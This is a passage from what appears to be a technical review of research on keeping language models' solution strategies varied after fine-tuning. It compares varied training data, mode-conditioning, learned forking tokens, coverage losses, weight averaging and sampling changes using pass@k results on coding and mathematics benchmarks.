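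Li and colleagues trained four models with one to eight billion parameters on both versions of each dataset. Training on the varied version raised pass@10 by 6.2 points on average and pass@1 by 0.65. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, pass@10 rose from 64.2% to 72.4%, while pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 39.2%. Pass@10 improved for all four models on both mathematics and mazes. On Python, the smallest model gained 12 points, but the others gained little or nothing. Li and colleagues attribute the mixed Python results to rapid overfitting on a small dataset.

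This design rules out the choice of problems as an explanation for the gain. It doesn't show that the varied solutions used different strategies, because Li and colleagues measured variety by edit distance for mazes and by embeddings of the full text for the other tasks. Two maze solutions can use the same method and differ only in route. In mathematics, the most varied subsets may often have combined solutions by different teacher models. Mixing styles raises coverage only if different styles work on different problems.

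Li and colleagues also tested whether a higher temperature could replace the varied data. They took two of the models trained on similar solutions and sampled from them at a temperature of 1.2. On mathematics, this raised the smaller model's pass@10 from 40.0% to 42.1%, well below the 48.6% it reached when trained on varied data and sampled at its normal temperature. On Python problems, the higher temperature gave both models a slightly better pass@10 than varied data did, but a pass@1 that was 6 to 8 points lower.

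### Choosing approaches before writing solutions

Selecting from existing solutions can't add a strategy that the generator never produced, so Gurung and colleagues created training data with the decision-tree method described earlier. They also tried a simpler version, adapted from a method called Verbalized Sampling, in which the model listed approaches with an estimated probability for each.

In both versions, the researchers prompted the model on each attempt to follow one of the approaches but to write as if it had thought of the approach itself. They discarded answers that mentioned the instruction, kept only the correct programs, and paired these with the original problem, so the training examples looked like ordinary ones. They also tested the trained model with ordinary prompts.

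The table shows averages over LiveCodeBench and OJBench, two benchmarks that were not in the training data. As in the training set, "hard" problems are those that the original model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

| Training solutions | Correct solutions kept | Hard problems: pass@1 / 8 / 64 | All problems: pass@1 / 8 / 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.2 / 0.9 / 5.2% | 21.8 / 29.4 / 34.3% |
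| Independent, 4 attempts | 44 | 0.2 / 1.1 / 5.2% | 21.4 / 29.0 / 34.2% |
| Independent, 64 attempts | 749 | 0.2 / 1.8 / 6.5% | 21.5 / 29.2 / 35.0% |
| Independent, 64 attempts, temperature 1.5 | 1,080 | 0.3 / 2.1 / 7.9% | 21.9 / 30.1 / 36.0% |
| Decision tree, 4 attempts | 220 | 1.4 / 6.7 / 15.5% | 20.6 / 32.7 / 40.9% |
| List of approaches, 4 attempts | 194 | 1.8 / 7.6 / 17.5% | 20.9 / 33.2 / 42.0% |

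The results on hard problems somewhat exaggerate the benefit. The original model does badly on these problems by definition, so a retrained model that failed on different problems would look better there even if it were no better overall. The results on all problems avoid this bias and still show pass@64 rising by 7 to 8 points and pass@1 falling by about one point. A model that spreads its attempts over more strategies would produce this pattern, since it sometimes gives up a working strategy to try another.

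Training on varied solutions gave much higher coverage than training on independently sampled ones, even when independent sampling used 16 times as many attempts and produced several times as many correct solutions. The gap remained when the independent solutions came from a far larger model, with 235 billion parameters. With a longer limit on answers, training on that model's solutions gave a pass@64 of 13.4% on the hard problems, compared with 20.1% and 22.8% for training on the small model's own varied solutions.

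The gains were largest on problems of intermediate difficulty. The decision-tree method raised pass@64 from 20.0% to 28.0% on the problems that LiveCodeBench rates as hard, but only from 2.0% to 2.4% on OJBench's hard problems. A second strategy probably doesn't help if the model can't carry out any strategy that works.

### Training on varied solutions that are wrong

Gurung and colleagues also trained models only on solutions that had failed the tests. On the hard problems, pass@64 was 12.8% with wrong solutions from the decision tree and 14.8% with wrong solutions from the list, both well above the 7.9% from the best set of correct independent solutions. Training on the correct varied solutions instead added 2.7 points with either method.

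A failed program can still be a useful example, because it may follow a sound approach and contain a single bug. Du and colleagues also found that training on 50 wrong solutions worked about as well as training on 50 correct ones, with a pass@1 of 21.2% and 19.3% respectively. They suggest that the model learned more from the structure of the reasoning than from the final answers.

The amount of data is an unlikely explanation. Most attempts fail, so the sets of wrong solutions were probably much larger than the sets of correct ones. But training on wrong independent solutions left pass@64 on LiveCodeBench almost unchanged, at 49.9% compared with 50.3% for the original model. Training on wrong solutions from the decision tree raised it to 55.1%.

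The planning step is harder to rule out as a cause. A model that receives an approach in advance may reason more directly or commit to a plan sooner, whatever the approach is. Training on such solutions could teach a model to work more effectively without making its choice of strategy more even. An experiment could test this by planning one approach per problem and using it for all four attempts. If coverage rose as much as it did with different approaches, their variety would not be the cause.

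The higher pass@1 on hard problems could come from better execution or from moving attempts away from a favourite strategy that fails on those problems. Gurung and colleagues judged variety by its effects on performance and did not count the strategies in the trained models' answers.

Their other experiments suggest that the effect is not specific to one model or to programming. With a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, pass@64 on the held-out hard problems was 19.9% and 20.8% after training on varied solutions, and at most 14.9% after training on independent ones. They also trained models to plan the next passage of a novel. A plan succeeded if it lowered the original model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the real passage by at least 15%. With 32 plans per passage, the model trained on listed approaches succeeded on 4.1% of passages, compared with 2.1% after training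 on independent plans and 2.0% before any training.

The gain in coverage from varied training data lasted through reinforcement learning for the Qwen model but not for Nemotron. Afterwards, Qwen's pass@64 on the held-out hard problems was 18.0% with the decision tree, 16.0% with the list and 10.9% with four independent attempts. Nemotron's was 31.0%, 33.6% and 33.3%, respectively.

### Survey answers and human programs

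For most reasoning problems, nobody knows what mix of strategies a model should reproduce. Skobelev and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using human data, whose variety they could measure directly. They fine-tuned four models with two to four billion parameters on these data, using the ordinary loss.

The first data came from three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked one survey question and listed the possible answers. The researchers calculated the model's collision probability from its probabilities for those answers, without sampling. For people, they used the share of respondent pairs in the group that gave the same answer.

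Suppose that 60 respondents split evenly between two answers. Then 870 of the 1,770 possible pairs agree, or 49%. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a collision probability of 0.82, so its collision ratio is about 1.67.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, meaning their answers were much less varied than people's. The fourth started closer to 1. Fine-tuning on about 3,000 answers brought all four close to the human level.

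Two complete programs are almost never identical, so the researchers measured how similar the CodeNet programs were. They removed comments, standardised names and turned each program into a syntax tree, which represents its structure. They then counted the fewest edits needed to turn one tree into the other, where an edit inserts, deletes or relabels one node. The similarity is one minus the ratio of edits to the total number of nodes in both trees. For example, two trees of 50 nodes each that are 20 edits apart have a similarity of 0.8.

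The two Qwen models started out more varied than people and the two Gemma models less varied, so the shift towards the human level described earlier was a decrease in variety for Qwen and an increase for Gemma. Before training, one of the models produced usable programs for only 986 of the 2,647 problems, so Skobelev and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the problems included both before and after training, and got the same result.

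Matching the average similarity of human programs doesn't guarantee the right mix of strategies. Programs can differ a lot in structure and still use the same algorithm, so a model could reach the human average with too few algorithms and too much variety in how it writes them. The experiment also did not test whether the more human-like mix raised pass@k.

### Many answers to one prompt, or one answer to each of many

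These results seem to conflict with the Countdown and GSM8K experiments, in which plain fine-tuning on evenly balanced strategies left models skewed on individual problems. The main difference is that CodeNet's training data contains many people's solutions to the same problem, while every Countdown puzzle came with only one solution.

The surveys show that the prompts don't have to be identical. If 3,000 training answers were spread evenly over the 18,270 combinations of question and group that Skobelev and colleagues tested in the General Social Survey, about 85% of the answers would be the only one for their combination. But the same questions recur with different groups, so a model can easily learn from many similar prompts, which corresponds to a large K in the nearest-neighbour model. Two mathematics problems usually share much less text, so the model has more details to tie a strategy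 to.

The surveys also made overfitting easier to notice. A survey answer is a single choice, so a model that puts too much probability on one answer has a clearly higher loss on new respondents. Skobelev and colleagues used that loss to decide when to stop training. In a long solution, a skewed choice of strategy barely changes the average loss, so the skew could grow unnoticed under the same stopping rule.

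Training on a different solution each time a problem repeats may also limit overconfidence. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained a model about eight times on each of 579 mathematics problems. When the solution was the same every time, the trained model gave each token of the original model's solutions about 10% less probability on average, mostly because it put even more probability on tokens that the original model already favoured. This hardly happened when the model saw a new correct solution each time. Both versions solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh averaged the change over all tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether new solutions also kept the choice of strategy more even.

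## Intervention studies: changing how the model is conditioned, trained or sampled

When a model is trained on more varied solutions, the strategy used in each attempt still depends on the model. With mode-conditioning, the user chooses the strategy instead and can request, for example, fifty answers with one strategy and fifty with the other. Other researchers have not given users this choice, but have changed the model's training loss, its final weights or the way it begins an answer. Most of these methods raised coverage, but few experiments directly measured how often the model used each strategy.

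### Separate models and prefixes

Wu and colleagues tried two forms of mode-conditioning. Both start from training solutions whose strategy is known.

The separate-models method divides the solutions by strategy and trains one model on each part, using the same total data and computation as a single model. For k attempts at a problem, it draws k/2 samples from each model. By the inequality given earlier, this split fails less often than random draws from an even mixture whenever the strategies have different success rates.

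With prefixes, a single model trains on all the solutions, each preceded by a short label such as "Mode 1" or "Mode 2". At test time, half the attempts begin with each label.

A label also makes it pointless to memorise which strategy goes with each problem, because the label already predicts the strategy perfectly and incidental cues in the problem can't improve that prediction.

A further star-graph experiment by Nguyen and colleagues fits this reasoning. They kept the forward solutions, which had made coverage shrink, but added a sentence before the first step that listed the variables the target depends on and named the branch to take. After 16 epochs, both models solved nearly every problem within 32 attempts, with a pass@1 of 0.93 for one and 0.80 for the other. The calculations still ran forward, which counters the objection that reverse solutions help only because their steps are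 easier. But the added sentence shows the model how to find the right branch, whereas a strategy label doesn't indicate which strategy will work.

Each form of mode-conditioning has a drawback. When each strategy has its own model, each model learns from only part of the data and doesn't benefit from what the other learns. A single model with prefixes can use what it learns about language and mathematics for both strategies, but it needs enough capacity for both and may not always use the strategy that the prefix specifies. Wu and colleagues also considered asking for a strategy in the prompt, but expected this to be unreliable, especially for strategies that a model rarely uses.

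### Equal numbers of searches on Countdown

On individual Countdown puzzles, both forms kept each algorithm's share close to 0.5, so the model with prefixes must have followed its labels.

Separate models produced the gains described earlier of up to 8 percentage points on the natural puzzles and 20 on the adversarial ones with 1,024 samples. Prefixes also beat ordinary training at most model sizes, but separate models did better. The two search algorithms have little in common beyond basic arithmetic, so a shared model probably gains little from learning both.

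In the random-partition control, two models trained on random halves of the data sometimes beat ordinary training but never beat models trained on data divided by algorithm. Part of the gain from dividing by algorithm may therefore come from sampling two models.

### Two teachers with different styles

Datasets of solutions to mathematics problems rarely label the strategy used, but the people who build them usually know which teacher model wrote each solution. Wu and colleagues therefore treated each teacher's style as a strategy. In their first set of experiments, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote fairly short solutions to problems from NuminaMath, a large mathematics collection. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 base models ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured pass@k on MATH-500.

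Training on a plain mixture of both teachers' solutions worked at best about as well as training on the better teacher's solutions alone, and sometimes worse. Mode-conditioning with the same solutions raised pass@k by up to 10% for the smallest Qwen model and 15% for the largest OLMo2 model. Using prefixes generally worked better than training separate models, the reverse of the Countdown result. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the two styles requiring some of the same knowledge.

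In the second set of experiments, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was fine-tuned on long solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 to OpenThoughts3 problems, then tested on AIME 2025. Training on the plain mixture again did no better than training on the better teacher's solutions alone. The mode-conditioned model matched the plain mixture's pass@1,024 with 256 samples, and its coverage kept rising with more samples. An earlier preprint by Wu and colleagues gave the figure as 128 samples, not 256. Mode-conditioning helped at every dataset size tested from 5,000 to 20,000 examples, and helped most at the smallest.

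Suppose that only one teacher's style works on a problem, and that it rarely succeeds on any single attempt. Mode-conditioning gives that style half of the samples. An ordinary model would need four times as many samples if it were skewed enough to use the style in only about one in eight.

However, Wu and colleagues report coverage for these models, not how often the ordinary model used each teacher's style or whether each problem had solutions by both teachers. If every problem did, we would expect the model to use the two styles about equally, based on the GSM8K experiment. The gain would then need another explanation, such as one style interfering with the other during training. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a few of them can shift where the two curves meet.

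The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning. Models given ordinary fine-tuning or mode-conditioning beforehand reached the same pass@1 on MATH-500, but the mode-conditioned ones had higher coverage with two or more samples. This also held for a method that rewards pass@k directly. Wu and colleagues tested only separate models, because a model with prefixes would probably need an extra reward to keep following them. Reinforcement learning can drive a single model towards one strategy, but two models can settle on different ones. That might be true of any two separately trained models, so a random-partition control would be useful here too.

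### Finding strategies by clustering gradients

When nobody knows which strategy or teacher produced a solution, Wu and colleagues infer a label from the way the solution would change the model:

1. For each training example, they compute the gradient of the solution's log-probability. This lists how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of that solution.
2. They compress the gradient to a much shorter list by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
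3. They group examples with similar gradients into clusters.
4. They treat each cluster as a strategy and apply mode-conditioning as before.

The first test of the method used the short solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, with the teachers' names hidden. The clusters recovered the teachers with an F1 score of 98.7%, which means that each cluster contained few solutions by the wrong teacher and missed few by the right one. Mode-conditioning on the clusters raised coverage almost exactly as much as mode-conditioning on the true names.

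Wu and colleagues then clustered ordinary NuminaMath data, which had no known strategies to recover, and improved on standard training by up to 10% on MATH-500. This result is more useful because most training data has no labels, but it is harder to interpret. The clusters are based on gradients, which depend on the problem as well as the solution, so they could separate geometry from algebra instead of one method from another. Half of the attempts at a geometry problem might then begin with the algebra label. The clusters were also compared only with standard training. Dividing data at random had sometimes helped too, so it could account for part of the gain.

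### Labels that the model learns to use

Gradient clustering sets the labels before mode-conditioned training begins. In *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*, Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025) instead let the labels acquire their meaning during training. They reserve six numbered tokens, begin each answer with one of them, and train on four solutions to every question.

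At each step, the method computes the loss of every solution after every token. It then pairs solutions with tokens so that the total loss is lowest, never using one token for two solutions to the same question. For example, with two tokens and two solutions, A and B, the losses might be 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B after the first token, and 0.78 for A and 0.95 for B after the second. Pairing the first token with A and the second with B gives a total loss of 1.75, while the opposite pairing gives 1.68, so the model trains on the opposite pairing. This training lowers those two losses further, which makes a similar pairing more likely the next time. Small initial differences between the tokens can therefore grow until the tokens have distinct roles.

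Random pairing gives the tokens no such roles. If each token is equally likely to precede every kind of solution, it carries no information about which kind follows, and the model predicts best by ignoring it.

Jia and colleagues applied their method, set-supervised fine-tuning, to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 questions and solutions from several teacher models, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini, Claude and GPT-OSS-120B. The table compares models trained on the same solutions.

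| Training method | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2024, vote of 32 | AIME 2025, vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, random tokens | 58.2% | 52.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Random pairing at each step | 61.8% | 55.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Best pairing at each step | 64.1% | 58.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% |

Coverage was also higher than with ordinary fine-tuning at nearly every number of samples up to 32. On AIME 2025, the ordinary model matched it only with more attempts and a higher temperature, which lowered its single-sample accuracy. But random pairing produced at least half of the improvement in pass@1, so the learned roles of the tokens cannot explain all of it.

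The tokens did acquire different roles. After random pairing, all six led to similar accuracy and reasoning length. After the best pairing, four of them reached about 65% on AIME 2024 with clearly different reasoning lengths, while the other two led to shorter and less accurate reasoning. In a version with the same four sources for every question, one token became tied to DeepSeek-R1's solutions and another to Gemini's. The roles partly reflect how long the model reasons, because the training set included solutions from GPT-OSS-120B at both medium and high effort. Jia and colleagues also give examples of tokens that lead to different mathematical approaches.

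A short round of reinforcement learning then taught the model which token to use on each question. It updated only the probability of the opening token and used the full answers just to calculate the reward. This training is meant to produce informed skew, but the user can still request any of the tokens. Pass@1 rose from 38.9% to 42.1% on LiveCodeBench, but by less than one point on either AIME test.

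### A loss that counts several attempts

A developer can also leave the data unlabelled and change what the model gains from being confident. Chen and colleagues, who traced falling coverage to overconfidence, replaced cross-entropy with a loss that assumes N attempts. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability of p, the loss is

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N).

This is the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of N samples gives that answer. With N = 1, it is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger N, its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

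F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With N = 64, F is 0.97 when p is 0.001, 0.58 when p is 1/64, and 0.008 when p is 0.1. An answer the model already gives in one attempt out of ten is almost certain to appear in 64 attempts, so training nearly stops raising its probability, and the remaining probability can stay on other answers.

When a model writes out its reasoning, Chen and colleagues estimate the probability of the final answer by sampling many lines of reasoning that could lead to it. The probability of the exact text would be unsuitable because it is too small. A 300-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, so F would be practically 1 and the loss would behave like cross-entropy.

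They trained Llama-3-8B on worked MATH solutions with N = 64. After five epochs, pass@64 was 64.3%, compared with 60.9% for cross-entropy, but pass@1 was lower, at 7.8% compared with 9.9%. In their experiments with direct answers, coverage for a given number of attempts was best when N was close to that number, so no single model was best for every number of attempts.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, found the same trade-off in another model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH answers without reasoning. The coverage loss with N = 64 raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. They derive this loss from a more general rule that weights each training example by how much raising the probability of its answer would improve the final result. For a majority vote, the weight is greatest when the correct answer is close to winning.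 Training with these weights raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 23.9% to at most 26.2%, a small gain given standard errors of about two points.

Neither study measures how often the model uses each strategy. A loss that limits the model's confidence in an answer does not directly limit its confidence in a strategy, because the model could spread its probability over several answers that all come from the same strategy.

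Chen and colleagues came closer to controlling individual choices in an experiment with formal proofs, where they applied the factor F separately to each proof step, called a tactic. This discourages the model from giving any one tactic a probability far above 1/N, so a larger N spreads probability over more tactics at each step. Changing N had little effect on how many theorems from Lean's mathematics library the model proved. The model trained with cross-entropy proved 55.6% of them within about 4,000 attempts, and the best alternative proved 56.5%.

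Dividing the attempts among five models trained with different values of N worked much better. They proved 62.2% of the theorems, compared with 57.0% for the cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts. On MiniF2F, a separate benchmark, the figures were 43.6% and 39.5%. As with separate models in mode-conditioning, the gain came from combining models that search differently, though combining any five models might have produced some of it.

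### Averaging early and late weights

In Dang and colleagues' experiments, models had higher pass@k early in fine-tuning and higher pass@1 later. The researchers averaged an early checkpoint, usually the one after the first epoch, with a late one, setting each parameter to the midpoint of its two values. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either checkpoint.

The averaged model could achieve a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. On GSM8K, both of its scores kept rising as fine-tuning continued, while ordinary checkpoints lost coverage. On MATH-500, averaging improved accuracy by 5–7% when a majority vote or a scoring model chose the answer from many samples. Averaged models also improved more steadily during later reinforcement learning and needed less data.

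Raising the sampling temperature did not have the same effect as averaging the weights. When Dang and colleagues sampled the GSM8K checkpoints at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, no ordinary checkpoint reached the final averaged model's pass@k. Both methods made success rates more similar across problems, but a higher temperature lowered the average success rate, whereas weight averaging raised it.

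By a rough calculation, averaging an early and a late checkpoint could make the model favour one strategy less strongly than the late checkpoint does, though it would still favour it. Suppose that the scores at the deciding token change in proportion to the weights, which is only approximately true. If the early checkpoint uses strategy A in 60% of samples on some problem and the late one uses it in 99%, the odds of A are 1.5 and 99. The averaged model's odds are the square root of their product, about 12, so A's share is 92%. Strategy B's share rises from 1% in the late checkpoint to almost 8%. Dang and colleagues did not measure strategy shares after averaging, so their results do not show whether this happened.

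### Starting from different first words

Changes to sampling require no training, and they seem able to improve results. Dang and colleagues estimated what Gemma-2-2B could achieve on GSM8K if it gave its four most likely distinct answers instead of four random samples. The best pass@4 rose from 0.67 to 0.83. But finding those answers requires many samples, so the method is better suited to measuring wasted attempts than to practical use.

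To vary the samples, Nguyen and colleagues started each attempt with a token chosen uniformly at random from the model's eight most likely first tokens, then let the model continue. On GSM8K, this recovered much of the coverage that models fine-tuned on part of MetaMathQA had lost late in training.

This can greatly increase the share of a rare strategy. If its opening token has a probability of 1% and is among the eight most likely, the strategy's share rises to 12.5%. By the formula given earlier, a temperature of 1.6 would raise a 1% share of a two-way choice to only about 5%. Reaching 12.5% would take a temperature of about 2.4, which would also make every later token more random and ruin many solutions.

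Nguyen and colleagues compared the method with temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6 at several points in training. The table shows the results after the first and eighth epochs.

| Model | Epoch | Measure | Eight first tokens | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | pass@1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| | 1 | pass@64 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| | 8 | pass@1 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
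| | 8 | pass@64 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| EvoLM-1B | 1 | pass@1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| | 1 | pass@64 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| | 8 | pass@1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| | 8 | pass@64 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Varying the first token was clearly better than raising the temperature after one epoch, when high temperatures badly damaged the answers. After eight epochs, the two methods had practically the same pass@64 when the temperature was 1.3. Varying the first token also had only a small lead with eight samples, at 0.73 against 0.72 for Qwen and 0.48 against 0.46 for EvoLM. Nguyen and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that changing the initial choice does more than adding randomness. The table supports this better for early checkpoints than for late ones, although only the late ones had lost coverage.

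The results are stronger evidence for their other conclusion, that fine-tuning suppresses alternative solutions without erasing them. Changing the first token doesn't train the model, so if the model then solves a new problem, it could already write that solution. Raising the temperature supports the same conclusion, because it only changes how often existing options appear. It is less clear whether the recovered solutions use different strategies, since "To" and "Let" can both introduce the same method, and Nguyen and colleagues did not classify the answers in this experiment. Varying the first token also cannot help if the strategies diverge only later in the solution, or if the rarer strategy starts with a token ranked ninth or lower in likelihood.

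### Assigning strategies by prompt in a mathematics competition

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports a case in which requesting different strategies did not help. Nitarach tested this on AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and limits on hardware and time. The system ran the open model gpt-oss-120b, usually with eight attempts per problem, and chose an answer by weighted majority vote. Nitarach added three prompts to the original, each requesting a different strategy: trying small cases first, working backwards from the constraints, or classifying the problem and applying a standard technique.

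| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original only (average of 21 runs) | 39.3 |
| 5 original, 1 of each other prompt | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each prompt | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |

The scores show no benefit from more varied prompts, but they don't establish Nitarach's conclusion that such prompts make performance worse. The standard deviation between identical runs was 1.7 problems, and two of the three mixtures scored slightly above the average of the original prompt.

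One of Nitarach's explanations is that the new prompts were weaker, so any gain in variety came with a loss of accuracy. The single-prompt results support this, although each comes from one run. Another explanation is that sampling at a temperature of 1.0 already makes the attempts' errors independent. If so, varied prompts should have helped more at a temperature of 0.5, but the even mixture solved 36 problems there and the original prompt alone solved 38.

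Nitarach also estimated the correlation between attempts, but the estimates cannot show whether the model kept repeating the same mistakes. The formula uses the same attempts to estimate both the success rate and the agreement between pairs, so it always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, however many are correct. Nitarach lists exactly these values, which are −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen. The estimates are therefore negative in all 19 cases, and this is not evidence that varied prompts have nothing to improve.

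The result is compatible with the gains from mode-conditioning, partly because coverage requires only one correct attempt, whereas a majority vote requires the correct answer to be the most common. Suppose the usual strategy finds the right answer in 10% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 40%, while an alternative is right in 60% of attempts and never gives that wrong answer. If two of the eight attempts switch to the alternative, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 57% to 91%. But the wrong answer still gets 2.4 votes on average, compared with 1.8 for the right one.

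The competition model also had little room to improve its coverage. According to the organisers' analysis, gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 problems within 20 attempts and about 49 within 100. Nitarach attributes the gap between these figures and the competition scores to correct answers that lost the vote, though part of the gap comes from the larger number of attempts.

The other difference is that Wu and colleagues trained their models on worked examples of each strategy, while Nitarach relied on instructions and did not report whether the attempts followed them. Jia and colleagues' results suggest that training matters even for a majority vote. On AIME 2025, their trained tokens raised the accuracy of a 32-sample vote by ten percentage points (three of the 30 problems) over ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions.
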